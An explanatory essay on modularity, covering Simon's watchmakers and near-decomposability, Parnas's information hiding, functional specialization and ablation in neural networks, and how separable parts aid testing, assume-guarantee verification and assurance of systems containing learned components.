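# Modularity in learned systems: how dividing a system into parts manages complexity, and why trained systems resist it

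## Modules, interfaces and learned systems

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. Cars, companies, computer programs and living bodies all have it to some extent. Engineers value it because they can build, test and replace one part without reworking the rest. Neural networks, the systems behind current image recognition and chatbots, get their inner workings from training rather than from a person writing them out. Training repeatedly adjusts the network based only on how well the whole performs, so nothing guarantees that the result divides into parts.

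"Modularity" has no single agreed meaning. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) surveys its uses across several fields and finds a common definition, that an entity is modular if one can break it down into sub-entities, the modules. Fields differ on whether modules must also be independent, specialized, reusable or replaceable. A network may have one of these properties without the others.

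### Modules, interfaces and coupling

A payroll program might have one part that calculates the tax on each salary and another that prints the pay slips. The tax part takes an employee's gross pay and tax code and returns the tax due. The printing part takes that figure, along with the employee's name and gross pay, and lays out the page. When the government changes its tax rules, a programmer can replace the tax part, and the pay slips will still be correct provided that the new part accepts the same two inputs and returns the same kind of figure.

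Both parts are modules. A module is a part of a system whose components interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest of the system, through a limited interface. The interface is the agreed set of inputs and outputs through which a module affects other parts. The tax module's interface has two input values and one output value. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part alters the behaviour of another.

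Now suppose the slips also have to show each employee's tax band, and the programmer takes a shortcut by having the printing code read the band directly from the table of rates inside the tax module. The program works until a new law adds a band, the table gains a row, and the slips print nonsense. *Structured design* (Stevens, Myers and Constantine, 1974) ranks connections between modules by how much coupling they create, and a reference to another module's insides ranks worse than a call to the module by name. Once such a reference exists, anyone who changes the module may have to consider everything in it. Errors can also spread, as when a change in one part causes an error in a second, and fixing that error causes another in a third.

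Shared memory creates especially strong coupling. If M modules can all read and write the same N variables, each module can disturb every other through each variable, which makes N × M × (M − 1) paths along which errors can spread. By Stevens and colleagues' count, a program with only three modules and 25 shared variables has 150 such paths, even if the modules have no need to interact. A working system always has some coupling, since modules that exchange nothing do not form one system. The economist Herbert Simon used the term "near-decomposability" for the realistic case, in which the parts interact weakly but not negligibly.

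### Neural networks, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it. Its units, or neurons, are arranged in layers, and each holds one number at a time. A unit multiplies each number from units in the previous layer by a weight (the strength of that connection), then adds the products and a constant. It passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero, and the result goes to the next layer.

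A small network for reading handwritten digits might take the brightness values of 784 pixels, feed them to a middle layer of 100 units, and end in ten output units, one for each digit. The output unit with the highest number gives the answer. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 784 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 79,400 weights. Large language models have billions. The weights start out random and training changes them, without a programmer choosing their values.

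Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent lowers it. For each weight, the procedure computes how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight alone moved slightly, and then it shifts every weight a small step in the downhill direction:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is its slope with respect to the weight w, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

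A network with one weight, w, is enough to show the arithmetic. The network multiplies its input by w. Let the input be 2, the desired output 6, and the loss the squared error. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so a step with η = 0.05 moves w to 1.8. The output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3, where the loss is zero.

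Training a real network adjusts all the weights at once in the same way, usually on a small batch of examples at each step, and repeats this many thousands of times. End-to-end training means adjusting all parts of a system together to improve its final output. An ordinary loss has no term for which weight does what, so a network in which one weight serves two purposes has the same loss as a tidier network whose outputs are equally good.

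### Top-down and bottom-up design

The payroll program's makers designed it top-down, first dividing the task into specified parts and then building each part to its specification. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, treated a module as an assignment of responsibility and counted everything that the programmers of separate modules must settle before they start as part of the design decisions. A tester can therefore check the tax module against its specification before anyone has written a line of the printing code.

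For neural networks, bottom-up design means obtaining a system by searching over its low-level settings, so any internal structure comes from the search and isn't planned. (Programmers also use the phrase in a different sense, to mean assembling a system from small finished components.) Search is any procedure that tries or adjusts candidate systems and keeps what scores better, such as evolution or gradient descent. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from settings found by search on data. Its loss is a kind of specification, but covers only the behaviour of the whole system.

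In his paper, Parnas divided the same small indexing program into modules in two ways, once by the steps of the processing and once by information hiding, the rule that each module conceals a design decision from the others. The two versions differed greatly in how easily people could change or understand them, yet he noted that they might be identical once assembled into machine code. The machine needs only the runnable version. People use other descriptions of the program to understand and change it, and the module boundaries may exist only in those descriptions. A trained network comes with a runnable version and little else. Its makers can provide the training code and the layout of the layers, but no document gives the purpose of any individual weight.

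Dividing a system into modules after it has been built is hard even in ordinary software. Stevens and colleagues intended their techniques for designing modules from the start. Dividing an existing program usually makes it more complicated, because its parts overlap and depend on each other in too many places. They were describing programs written by people, with named variables and readable instructions to guide the division.

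### Structural and functional modularity

Structural modularity is the division of a network into groups according to its connections. The network is treated as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes modules as groups with dense connections inside them and sparse connections between them. A common score, Q, is the share of connections that fall within groups minus the share expected if the same connections were placed at random. For two groups of equal size, each fully connected inside, with a fraction p of all possible connections between them, Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)). This is 0 when every cross-connection exists and 0.5 when none does.

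A system is functionally modular when disabling one part harms one function and spares others. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, drew on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of mental modules for a fuller list of signs. A functional module carries out part of a larger function, responds only to certain kinds of input, can fail without making other modules fail, and has restricted access to outside information.

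Dividing a network's wiring into modules does not guarantee that each module will specialize in its own function. In an earlier experiment, Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network out of two halves of 100 units each and showed each half a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether the two had the same parity. An engineer would let each half read its own digit and send the other half a single bit, odd or even. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves, trained the network, and measured in three ways how far each half had specialized in its own digit. On two of the measures, specialization began to rise only when Q, which measures structural modularity on a scale that ends at 0.5, exceeded 0.49. At that point, fewer than 1% of the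 possible cross-connections were present. The third measure rose sooner, but not by much until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which is still a high degree of structural modularity, there was little or no specialization on any of the measures. Their 2025 experiments, with halves of 25 units, gave similar results. These toy networks show that structural modularity can occur without functional specialization, but not how often this happens in large networks.

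Part of the explanation may be that signals travel across more than one connection. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) argues that structural modules become functional ones only if paths of several connections also stay within the module boundaries. A group with few outgoing connections can still influence everything else within a few steps. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) adds that distinct functions often need to share information, in which case a strict boundary in the wiring could do harm.

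The reverse case, function without structure, needs only two units. Suppose a network passes on two numbers, a and b, through a middle layer in which one unit holds a + b and the other holds a − b. One output recovers a as half the sum of the units, and the other recovers b as half their difference. Both inputs connect to both units, and both units connect to both outputs, so the wiring does not divide into separate parts. With a = 5 and b = 3, the units hold 8 and 2. Setting the first unit to zero changes both outputs, to 1 and −1. Subtracting the units' average, 5, from each leaves 3 and −3, which changes the first output to 0 and keeps the second at 3. Setting both units to their average instead keeps the first output at 5 and changes the second to 0. The two functions are therefore entirely separate, though neither corresponds to a single unit.

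### Ablation and double dissociation

Interventions of this kind are called ablations. Researchers disable or replace part of a network, typically by setting its values to zero or to their average, and see what the network can no longer do. The method has its roots in neurology, where researchers studied patients with brain injuries. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca had patients who understood language but could hardly speak, while Carl Wernicke had patients who spoke fluently but incoherently and did not understand language. Post-mortems showed that the two groups had damage in different areas of the brain.

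Together the two sets of cases make a double dissociation, in which disabling part A harms only function A and disabling part B harms only function B. Either result alone is weak evidence that the functions rely on separate parts. Removing a tenth of a network's units might ruin its performance on a difficult task but not on an easy one, even though both tasks use the same units. If removing a different part ruins performance on the easy task but not the difficult one, the difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

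The outcome still depends on what one counts as a part. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks (networks that feed their own state back in at each time step) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. In one kind of network they ablated the units that seemed most specialized for either of two unrelated tasks, and their score for double dissociation was 0.00. When they first looked for combinations of units, as with the sum and difference above, and ablated those, the score rose to 0.47. They report similar separations in vision and language models, between content and style and between syntax and meaning. There, however, they tested whether similar items lie close together within each set of combinations and did not check which behaviour fails after an ablation, so the causal evidence covers only the recurrent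 networks. (Sharing units in this way is also a milder matter than superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.)

Ablation can mislead even when a system's modules are already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game. Engineers designed the chip top-down from registers, adders and similar circuits, and these transistors belong to simple circuits that one game needed and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call one of them "a Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording partly blame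 the choice of behaviours, because a game uses many functions at once, and they could have learned more from a test that used a single arithmetic operation.

### Divisions of the architecture

A neural network is visibly divided into parts, such as layers. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer also contains several attention heads, small units that work in parallel and determine, for each word, how much to draw on which other words. Engineers choose these divisions but do not assign them functions. A design with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, all built alike. Training may concentrate a function in one head, spread it over fifty, or give one head a share in several unrelated functions, all without changing the layout. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each piece of input to a few of many subnetworks. These subnetworks are called "experts", but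 the name is not evidence that each has a specialty.

Sun and Guyon distinguish task modularity, the division of an objective into sub-objectives, from model modularity, the division of an architecture into identifiable pieces. The two coincide in the payroll program because someone designed it that way. Béna and Goodman remark that recent deep learning models are composed of a few types of building block, but that it is unclear whether they are functionally modular in the way neuroscientists take the brain to be. People who have to rely on such a model face the practical question of whether they can still understand, test and change a system part by part when it comes from search.

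## How dividing a system reduces its complexity

Dividing a large task into smaller ones can greatly reduce the total work, but only under certain conditions. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated this with a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Each makes watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers often phone them. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts it down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora assembles ten parts into a small unit that stays together by itself, joins ten of those units into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

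### The watchmakers' arithmetic

Hora makes 100 small units, ten larger ones and the finished watch, which comes to 111 assemblies of ten steps each, or 1,110 steps. Tempus needs only 1,000 steps, so he would finish first if no calls interrupted them.

Suppose that each step carries a 1 in 100 chance of a call. Tempus completes a watch only if he gets through 1,000 steps in a row without a call, which happens in about 43 of every million attempts. Hora needs only ten such steps in a row to complete an assembly, and he succeeds nine times out of ten. Simon estimated Hora's advantage from three ratios. Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies. Tempus loses about 20 times as much work per interruption, an average of 100 parts to Hora's five or so. Tempus also needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes. Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives about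 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000.

An exact calculation gives about half that. Let p be the chance of an interruption at each step, and n the number of steps that must succeed in a row. An attempt succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n, so the watchmaker needs (1 − p)^−n attempts on average, and all but the last end in an interruption. Interruptions come once every 1/p steps on average. The expected number of steps is therefore

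((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch. Hora needs about 10.57 steps for each unit of n = 10, or about 1,174 steps for all 111 units, which is roughly 2,000 times fewer. Simon's figure is too high because he counted five steps for every attempt by Hora, although nine in ten of those attempts succeed and use all ten steps.

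The figure of 4,000 still circulates. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) repeats it and says that it holds given "even modest" chances of interruption. In fact the advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings:

| Chance of a call at each step | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora | Tempus's steps divided by Hora's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
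| 1 in 200 | 29,900 | 1,141 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |

The gap grows so quickly because the time needed to complete an unbroken run increases exponentially with its length. With a 1 in 100 chance of a call at each step, a watch of 2,000 parts would take Tempus about 23,000 times as long as a watch of 1,000. It would take Hora about twice as long if he kept to units of ten. But smaller units are not always better. If Hora joined everything in pairs, he would have to make 999 assemblies, which would take about 2,028 steps, because the extra joining would add more steps than he saved on interruptions.

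Simon called his assumptions unrealistic and did not take the numbers seriously as a model of nature. He wanted to explain why so many complex things consist of parts within parts, as bodies consist of organs and organs of cells. He argued that complex forms arise much faster when some of the intermediate stages are stable.

### Recognising partial success

Hora's method works because the units he has finished stay together. Simon's next example was a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. If a thief can't tell whether any dial is right until all ten are, he has to try, on average, half of the 100^10 combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can turn one dial until it clicks, leave it there and move on to the next. He then tries an average of about 50 settings per dial, or 500 in all.

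Both safes have ten separate dials, so the division into parts cannot explain the difference. The thief saves work only if he can tell that one dial is right while the others are still wrong. The number of tries also depends on how many dials must be right before the lock clicks. If it clicked only when both dials of a pair were right, he would have to solve five pairs with 10,000 combinations each, which would take about 25,000 tries. With two groups of five dials, he would need about ten billion.

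The setting where a dial clicks must also stay correct when the other dials move. If the right setting for the third dial changed whenever someone moved the seventh, the thief would have to keep going back to the third. In Simon's faulty lock, each dial's right setting doesn't depend on the others, so the thief has to set each dial only once.

The safe gains far more from division than the watch does because, as Simon noted, the thief searches blindly, while the watchmaker puts the parts together in the right order. He thought the watch example gave a very conservative estimate of the savings from division in natural evolution, and that the safe example might give too high an estimate. Engineers usually know more than the thief but less than the watchmaker. Testing one module against its specification helps them in the same way that a click helps the thief, by confirming that one dial is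 set correctly.

An ordinary training loss resembles the silent safe because it scores only the network as a whole. Training is still much better than blind search, because gradient descent has a slope to follow for every weight. But each slope is valid only for the current values of the other weights. It shows which small change would reduce the loss now, but not whether any weight or group of weights is finished.

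### Strong and weak interactions

Few real systems have parts as independent as the dials of the faulty safe. Simon wrote that in a nearly decomposable system, where interactions are strong within parts and weak between them, each part behaves over a short time almost as if the others were absent. Over a long time, the other parts affect it only through their overall state, not their details.

His illustration was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles in each. The table shows how strongly heat flows between each pair of cubicles. An entry of 40 means that in one hour each cubicle's temperature moves towards the other's by 40% of the difference between them.

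| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| **A2** | 40 | – | 0 | 1 |
| **B1** | 1 | 0 | – | 40 |
| **B2** | 0 | 1 | 40 | – |

A table like this is an interaction matrix. The large numbers lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the numbers outside them are small or zero. Mathematicians call such a matrix nearly block-diagonal.

Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A, and at 16 and 14 in room B. After three hours, the cubicles are all within a tenth of a degree of 24.7 in room A and 15.3 in room B. Without room B, room A would have settled at 25, so ignoring room B for three hours causes an error of only 0.3 degrees. The rooms take much longer to even out, but after ten days they differ by less than a tenth of a degree.

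During those ten days, one thermometer in each room is enough. Room B's average temperature would have followed the same course if both cubicles in room A had started at 25 instead of 30 and 20, because only room A's average affects it. To predict the building's temperatures, an observer can therefore study each room alone for the first few hours and then treat the building as two rooms instead of four cubicles.

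The approximation gets worse as the interactions between rooms get stronger. If each 1 in the table were a 20, room A would be at about 21 degrees after three hours, and ignoring room B would cause an error of four degrees. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, gave the general mathematics for representing a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus one summary system with a single variable per subsystem. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, showed that for any accuracy short of perfection, some non-zero strength of interaction is weak enough to achieve it. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, later derived how the accuracy depends on the strongest coupling between groups, among other things.

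The saving grows with the size of the system. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact. If the parts form 100 modules of ten, and modules affect each other only as wholes, an analyst has to consider 4,500 pairs of parts within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, a total of 9,450, or about 2% of the original number. Simon similarly remarked that someone studying how two nations interact does not need to study how each citizen of one interacts with each citizen of the other.

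To get this saving, the analyst has to know which parts belong together. If the rows and columns of the small table ran A1, B1, A2, B2, the large numbers would no longer form blocks, even though the building hadn't changed. With four cubicles, anyone can find the right order by eye. Yang (2025), in *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture*, points out that the matrices of real complex systems usually aren't arranged in blocks. He proposes splitting such a matrix by the strength of the interactions and looking for groups at each level of strength separately. A person still has to use knowledge of the subject to choose the cut-offs between levels.

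### Where the boundaries go

In software, the designer chooses the boundaries, and different choices can lead to very different amounts of later work. The program that Parnas divided in two ways produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index. It reads a list of lines, such as book titles, and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. "Sleeping dogs lie" also yields "dogs lie Sleeping" and "lie Sleeping dogs". The program then prints the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order, so a reader who remembers only one word of a title can look the title up under that word.

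Dividing the system by processing steps gives five modules. The input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, four characters to a cell. The circular-shift module makes a table of the addresses where the shifts begin. The alphabetizing module puts that table in order, the output module prints the result, and a control module runs the other four in sequence. Parnas thought most programmers would propose roughly this design, since it follows the flowchart they learn to draw first.

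His alternative has six modules. Five have roughly the same jobs as before, but the sixth, line storage, is the only one whose code depends on how the characters are stored in memory. The other modules access the text by calling its functions. For instance, CHAR(r, w, c) returns the cth character of the wth word in line r. The circular-shift module offers similar functions for the shifted lines, so the modules that use it do not depend on whether it keeps a table or computes each character on request.

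Suppose the programmers now want to store one character per memory cell instead of four, because the index is small and unpacking takes time. Parnas judged that every module in the design that follows the processing steps would need changes. The input module has to write the new layout, the circular-shift module has to compute different addresses, and the alphabetizing and output modules have to fetch characters differently to compare and print them. In the information-hiding design, the programmers rewrite only the line-storage module. CHAR(3, 2, 1) still returns the first letter of the second word of the third line.

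The designs have five and six modules, so the number of modules does not explain the difference. In the 1971 version of his paper, Parnas noted that choosing the number and size of modules does not determine the decomposition. It matters whether each decision that may change is contained in one module or spread across several. When the memory layout is part of the interface, it couples all the modules that use it. In terms of Simon's matrix, information hiding keeps the entries outside the blocks small.

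Parnas traced four other likely changes. A new input format affects one module in either design. If the lines no longer fit in memory, programmers must again change every module of the step-by-step design, but only the line storage module in the other. Storing the shifted lines in full, instead of using a table of addresses, affects three modules in the step-by-step design and one in the other. Spreading the sorting over time, instead of finishing it before printing starts, is awkward in the step-by-step design because the output module requires a finished index. In the other design, this change affects only the alphabetizing module.

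He also found a mistake in his own design, which showed that a clear and correct interface can still specify too much. The specification of the circular-shift module fixed the order of the shifts, although the other modules did not depend on that order. This ruled out a simpler program in which the circular-shift module produced the shifts in alphabetical order and the alphabetizing module had nothing to do.

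Information hiding can also slow a program down. If the program calls a function in another module every time it needs a character, it spends much of its time on those calls. Parnas proposed a tool that copies the code of such functions into the places that use them, and he accepted that the separation between modules might then be unclear in the final code. Programmers would therefore have to keep the divided version alongside the fast one.

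The evidence for all this is a worked example, not an experiment. The index program is small enough for a good programmer to write in a week or two. Parnas judged the information-hiding design easier to understand, but he called that judgement subjective. He advises starting with a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and giving each its own module. Programmers must therefore predict which decisions will change, and if they guess wrong, the boundaries may protect them from changes that never happen.

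Parnas also separated good boundaries from hierarchy, which Simon had treated together. In Parnas's sense, a program is hierarchical if its modules form levels and each module uses only modules on lower levels. Programmers can then remove the upper levels and build something else on the lower ones. But a hierarchical program's interfaces can still expose important design decisions, so finding levels in a system does not show that its parts are easy to replace.

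### Interactions that cross the boundaries

Simon conceded that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny share of all conceivable systems, but he thought them common in nature. He also saw that people might overestimate how common they are. If some important systems are complex without being hierarchical, he wrote, we may largely fail to observe or understand them, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than we have. The systems we understand well would then be mostly hierarchical, whatever the rest were like. Simon did not claim to know how much of the apparent prevalence of hierarchy this explains, though he thought at least half the explanation was that hierarchical systems evolve faster. His warning is more pressing for trained networks, because people can produce and use one without understanding how it works inside.

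In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers agreed that complex systems need hierarchy but called near-decomposability "a little optimistic". He argued that complex systems have connections that cut across the hierarchy, rather than being neatly nested like Russian dolls. Because these connections are nonlinear, their effects are hard to predict in any general way. He suggested that it might be better to think of such systems as both decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. In an earlier paper, *Boundaries, hierarchies and networks in complex systems* (2001), he wrote that hierarchies may overlap so much that it is hard to say which parts are subordinate to which.

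*Complex systems* (2011) notes that labour unions and business lobby groups affect government without being contained in it, and are active in other systems too. For example, one lobby group may influence both a government department's policy and a healthcare company's strategy. Simon had met the same difficulty in economics. He regarded the economy as nearly decomposable into industries, but made an exception for consumption, which is strongly linked to most of them.

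Such an exception does limited harm if analysts know about it, because they can treat the widely connected part separately. Nonlinear links are harder to handle. Suppose a sensor in cubicle A1 switches on a heater in room B whenever A1 is warmer than 28 degrees. At most temperatures the link does nothing, so analysts who measure average interactions might class it as weak. But the average temperature of room A is no longer enough to predict room B, because the heater switches on if A1 starts at 30 degrees and the other cubicle at 20, but not if both start at 25.

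The theorems behind near-decomposability do not rule out such cases. Fisher and Ando noted that the proofs strictly covered only linear relations, in which effects are proportional to causes. *Decomposability, Near Decomposability, and Balanced Price Change under Constant Returns to Scale* (Fisher, 1963) reports similar results for one kind of nonlinear economic model, so nonlinearity does not always spoil the approximation. Neural network units are also nonlinear. A unit that turns every negative number into zero passes nothing on until its input crosses a threshold, much like the sensor in A1. Small weights between two groups of units are therefore not enough to show that the groups can safely be treated as separate.

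## How separate parts help testing and oversight

If two parts of a system are separate, a tester can skip a great many tests. A tester who wrongly treats them as separate will miss the faults that arise between them.

Suppose the payroll program gains a third part, which calculates gross pay from time sheets. A tester lists ten conditions for each part: ten kinds of time sheet (with overtime, with unpaid leave and so on), ten tax situations and ten page layouts. If any condition might interact with any other, the tester has to try every combination, which takes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 tests. If the parts affect each other only through their interfaces, 40 tests are enough: ten for each part and, say, five for each of the two interfaces, to check that the parts handle things like units and negative amounts the same way. Six such parts in a row would need 85 tests instead of a million.

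These totals hold only if the parts interact solely through their interfaces. In the shortcut described earlier, the printing code read the tax band directly from a table inside the tax module. Page layouts can then interact with tax situations, so the tester needs 100 tests for that pair, ten for the time sheets and five for the remaining interface, which makes 115. If all three parts can change a shared variable, the tester needs to test all 1,000 combinations. A tester who doesn't know about the shortcut will run the 40 tests, see them all pass, and miss a payslip that is wrong only for one tax situation on one layout.

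Testing a part alone also requires a specification to test against, and inputs that cover everything the other parts might send. If all ten tax tests use positive amounts, but a correction for an earlier month can make gross pay negative, the tax part may pass every test and still fail in use.

### Faults, replacements and review

When a pay slip shows the wrong tax, a programmer can check the two inputs and the output of the part of the program that calculates tax. If the inputs are right and the output is wrong, the fault is in that part. If there are eight parts in a row and one is faulty, three checks are enough to find it, because checking the value halfway along the remaining parts rules out half of them. This works only if the programmer knows the correct value at each interface and no values pass between the parts by another route.

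In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) asked AI coding agents to write 69 programs that decide, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. The specification builds the decision from 15 geometric conditions and requires each program to output whether each condition is true, which made faults easy to locate. Of the 48 programs that passed an acceptance test, 21 later failed on at least one of a million random inputs. Ron and colleagues traced most of the faults to two conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs had computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. If the programs had output only the launch decision, a wrong answer would not have shown which condition was at fault.

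Replacing a part saves work for the same reason that testing it alone does. After a change in the tax rules, a tester can rerun only the ten tax tests and the ten interface tests. But the new part must preserve everything that the other parts rely on, including things that nobody wrote down. If the old tax part always rounded down, and the code that adds up the payroll depended on that, a new part that rounds to the nearest penny could meet its specification and still make the totals wrong.

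Overseers can also monitor a system at the interfaces between its parts. They can record what passes between the parts, or block a value that breaks a rule, such as a tax bill larger than the gross pay. This works if everything that matters passes through the interface in a form that people can interpret. But two parts of a neural network may exchange a list of 4,000 numbers, and an overseer may learn nothing from recording them all.

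Finally, several people can share the review, each understanding one part. They need written claims about every part, and somebody has to check that the claims fit together. Engineers of critical systems collect such claims in a dependability case, a written argument that a system has the properties it needs. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) suggests as a rule of thumb that reviewing the case should cost at most a tenth as much as constructing it. Divided review can miss faults at the boundaries between parts. If the reviewer of the time-sheet part expects the tax part to handle negative pay, and the reviewer of the tax part expects never to receive it, both will approve their parts and the program will still fail on negative pay.

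### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a method for closing such gaps. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) credits it to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. For each part, engineers write down an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour that must hold whenever the assumption does. They then verify each part alone and check that the guarantees of some parts satisfy the assumptions of others. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls this a fundamental pattern that many specifications follow.

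For two parts, M₁ and M₂, the simplest rule has two premises and a conclusion:

- ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩: whatever its surroundings do, M₁ ensures A.
- ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨P⟩: if A holds, M₂ ensures P.
- Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩: M₁ and M₂ running together ensure P.

The statement A is the interface between the two proofs. If each part can be in 1,000 states, the combined system may have a million, but nobody has to examine those combined states because each proof deals with only one part and A.

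For example, let M₁ be a car's distance sensor and M₂ its brake controller. The sensor takes 20 readings a second, and its guarantee A is that every reading is within 2 metres of the true distance. M₂ applies the brakes at the first reading of 45 metres or less. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 40 metres to stop, and starts more than 50 metres from a stationary obstacle. The property P is that the car stops before it reaches the obstacle.

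As long as the readings stay above 45 metres, the obstacle is more than 43 metres away. The car moves one metre before the next reading, so the obstacle is still more than 42 metres away when the brakes come on, and the car stops with at least two metres to spare. The engineer who proves this needs only one fact about the sensor, its 2-metre accuracy. The manufacturer can later fit a sensor that is accurate to 1 metre without checking the brakes again. A sensor accurate only to 5 metres would not satisfy A, because the brakes might come on when the obstacle is 39 metres away, which is too late for the car to stop in time.

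The simple rule doesn't apply when each part's guarantee depends on the other's. Hard braking tilts a car forward, so the sensor might be accurate only if the brakes are gentle, while the brakes work properly only if the sensor is accurate. Both guarantees could then fail together. Engineers usually handle such cases by reasoning step by step through time. They show that both guarantees hold at the start, and that each part keeps its guarantee for one more step if the other's has held so far.

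The method fails if no one can state and prove a guarantee for one of the parts. Suppose a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, and its estimates were within 2 metres on 99.9% of its test images. This result covers only a sample, so it does not prove A, which is a claim about every reading. The proof about the brakes is still valid, but it assumes A, which has not been proved, so it establishes nothing about the car.

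Using the percentage in place of A does not solve the problem, because whether the brakes can cope depends on whether bad readings come singly or in long runs. At 20 readings a second, one bad reading in 1,000 means one every 50 seconds on average, but the percentage can be the same in both cases. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recount how its perception system classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle, an unknown object and "other" during the last 5.6 seconds. Because the classification kept changing, the car never worked out her path, even though it had detected her.

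### Proofs about systems with neural networks

Researchers have begun to include neural networks in such proofs. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) writes the goal as Φ(W(S(N))), where N is the network, S the system around it, W the physical world and Φ the safety property. Engineers first derive a specification ψ for the network alone. They must then show that N satisfies ψ, and that the whole system is safe with any network that satisfies ψ.

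The work relies on a specification language called Vehicle, which lets engineers state ψ once and then use it to train the network, check the trained network with an automatic solver, and reason about the larger system in a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs). The paper mentions only one earlier attempt to verify such systems compositionally. An October 2026 research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, still describes the central challenge as combining local guarantees into assurance for the whole system.

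Solvers can handle only networks that are small by current standards. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that methods for guaranteeing robustness had scaled only to relatively simple systems, and not to the object detector of a self-driving car. Robustness here means that small changes to an input do not abruptly change the output. It is a weaker property than accuracy, since a robust network can be consistently wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby knew of work that verifies contracts for detecting traffic lanes, but engineers can solve that problem without machine learning.

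A faster solver would not remove the other difficulty, writing ψ. If a network receives a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, engineers can state which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. For a camera image, they would need a formula for identifying which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and people use neural networks for this task because nobody has such a formula.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

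Without guarantees for the parts, engineers can still test the whole system and count failures. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
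|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3 billion |

The last row of the table applies to commercial aviation. Regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, and the tolerable rate at about one failure in a billion hours. They use a more lenient standard than 95% confidence. If all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. Even by this standard, a test would have to run without failure for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

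The count is informative only if the tester draws the trials at random from the conditions of real use and can reliably tell whether each one succeeded. The system and its surroundings must also stay the same afterwards. Retraining a neural network produces a different system, so strictly speaking the tester must start the count again.

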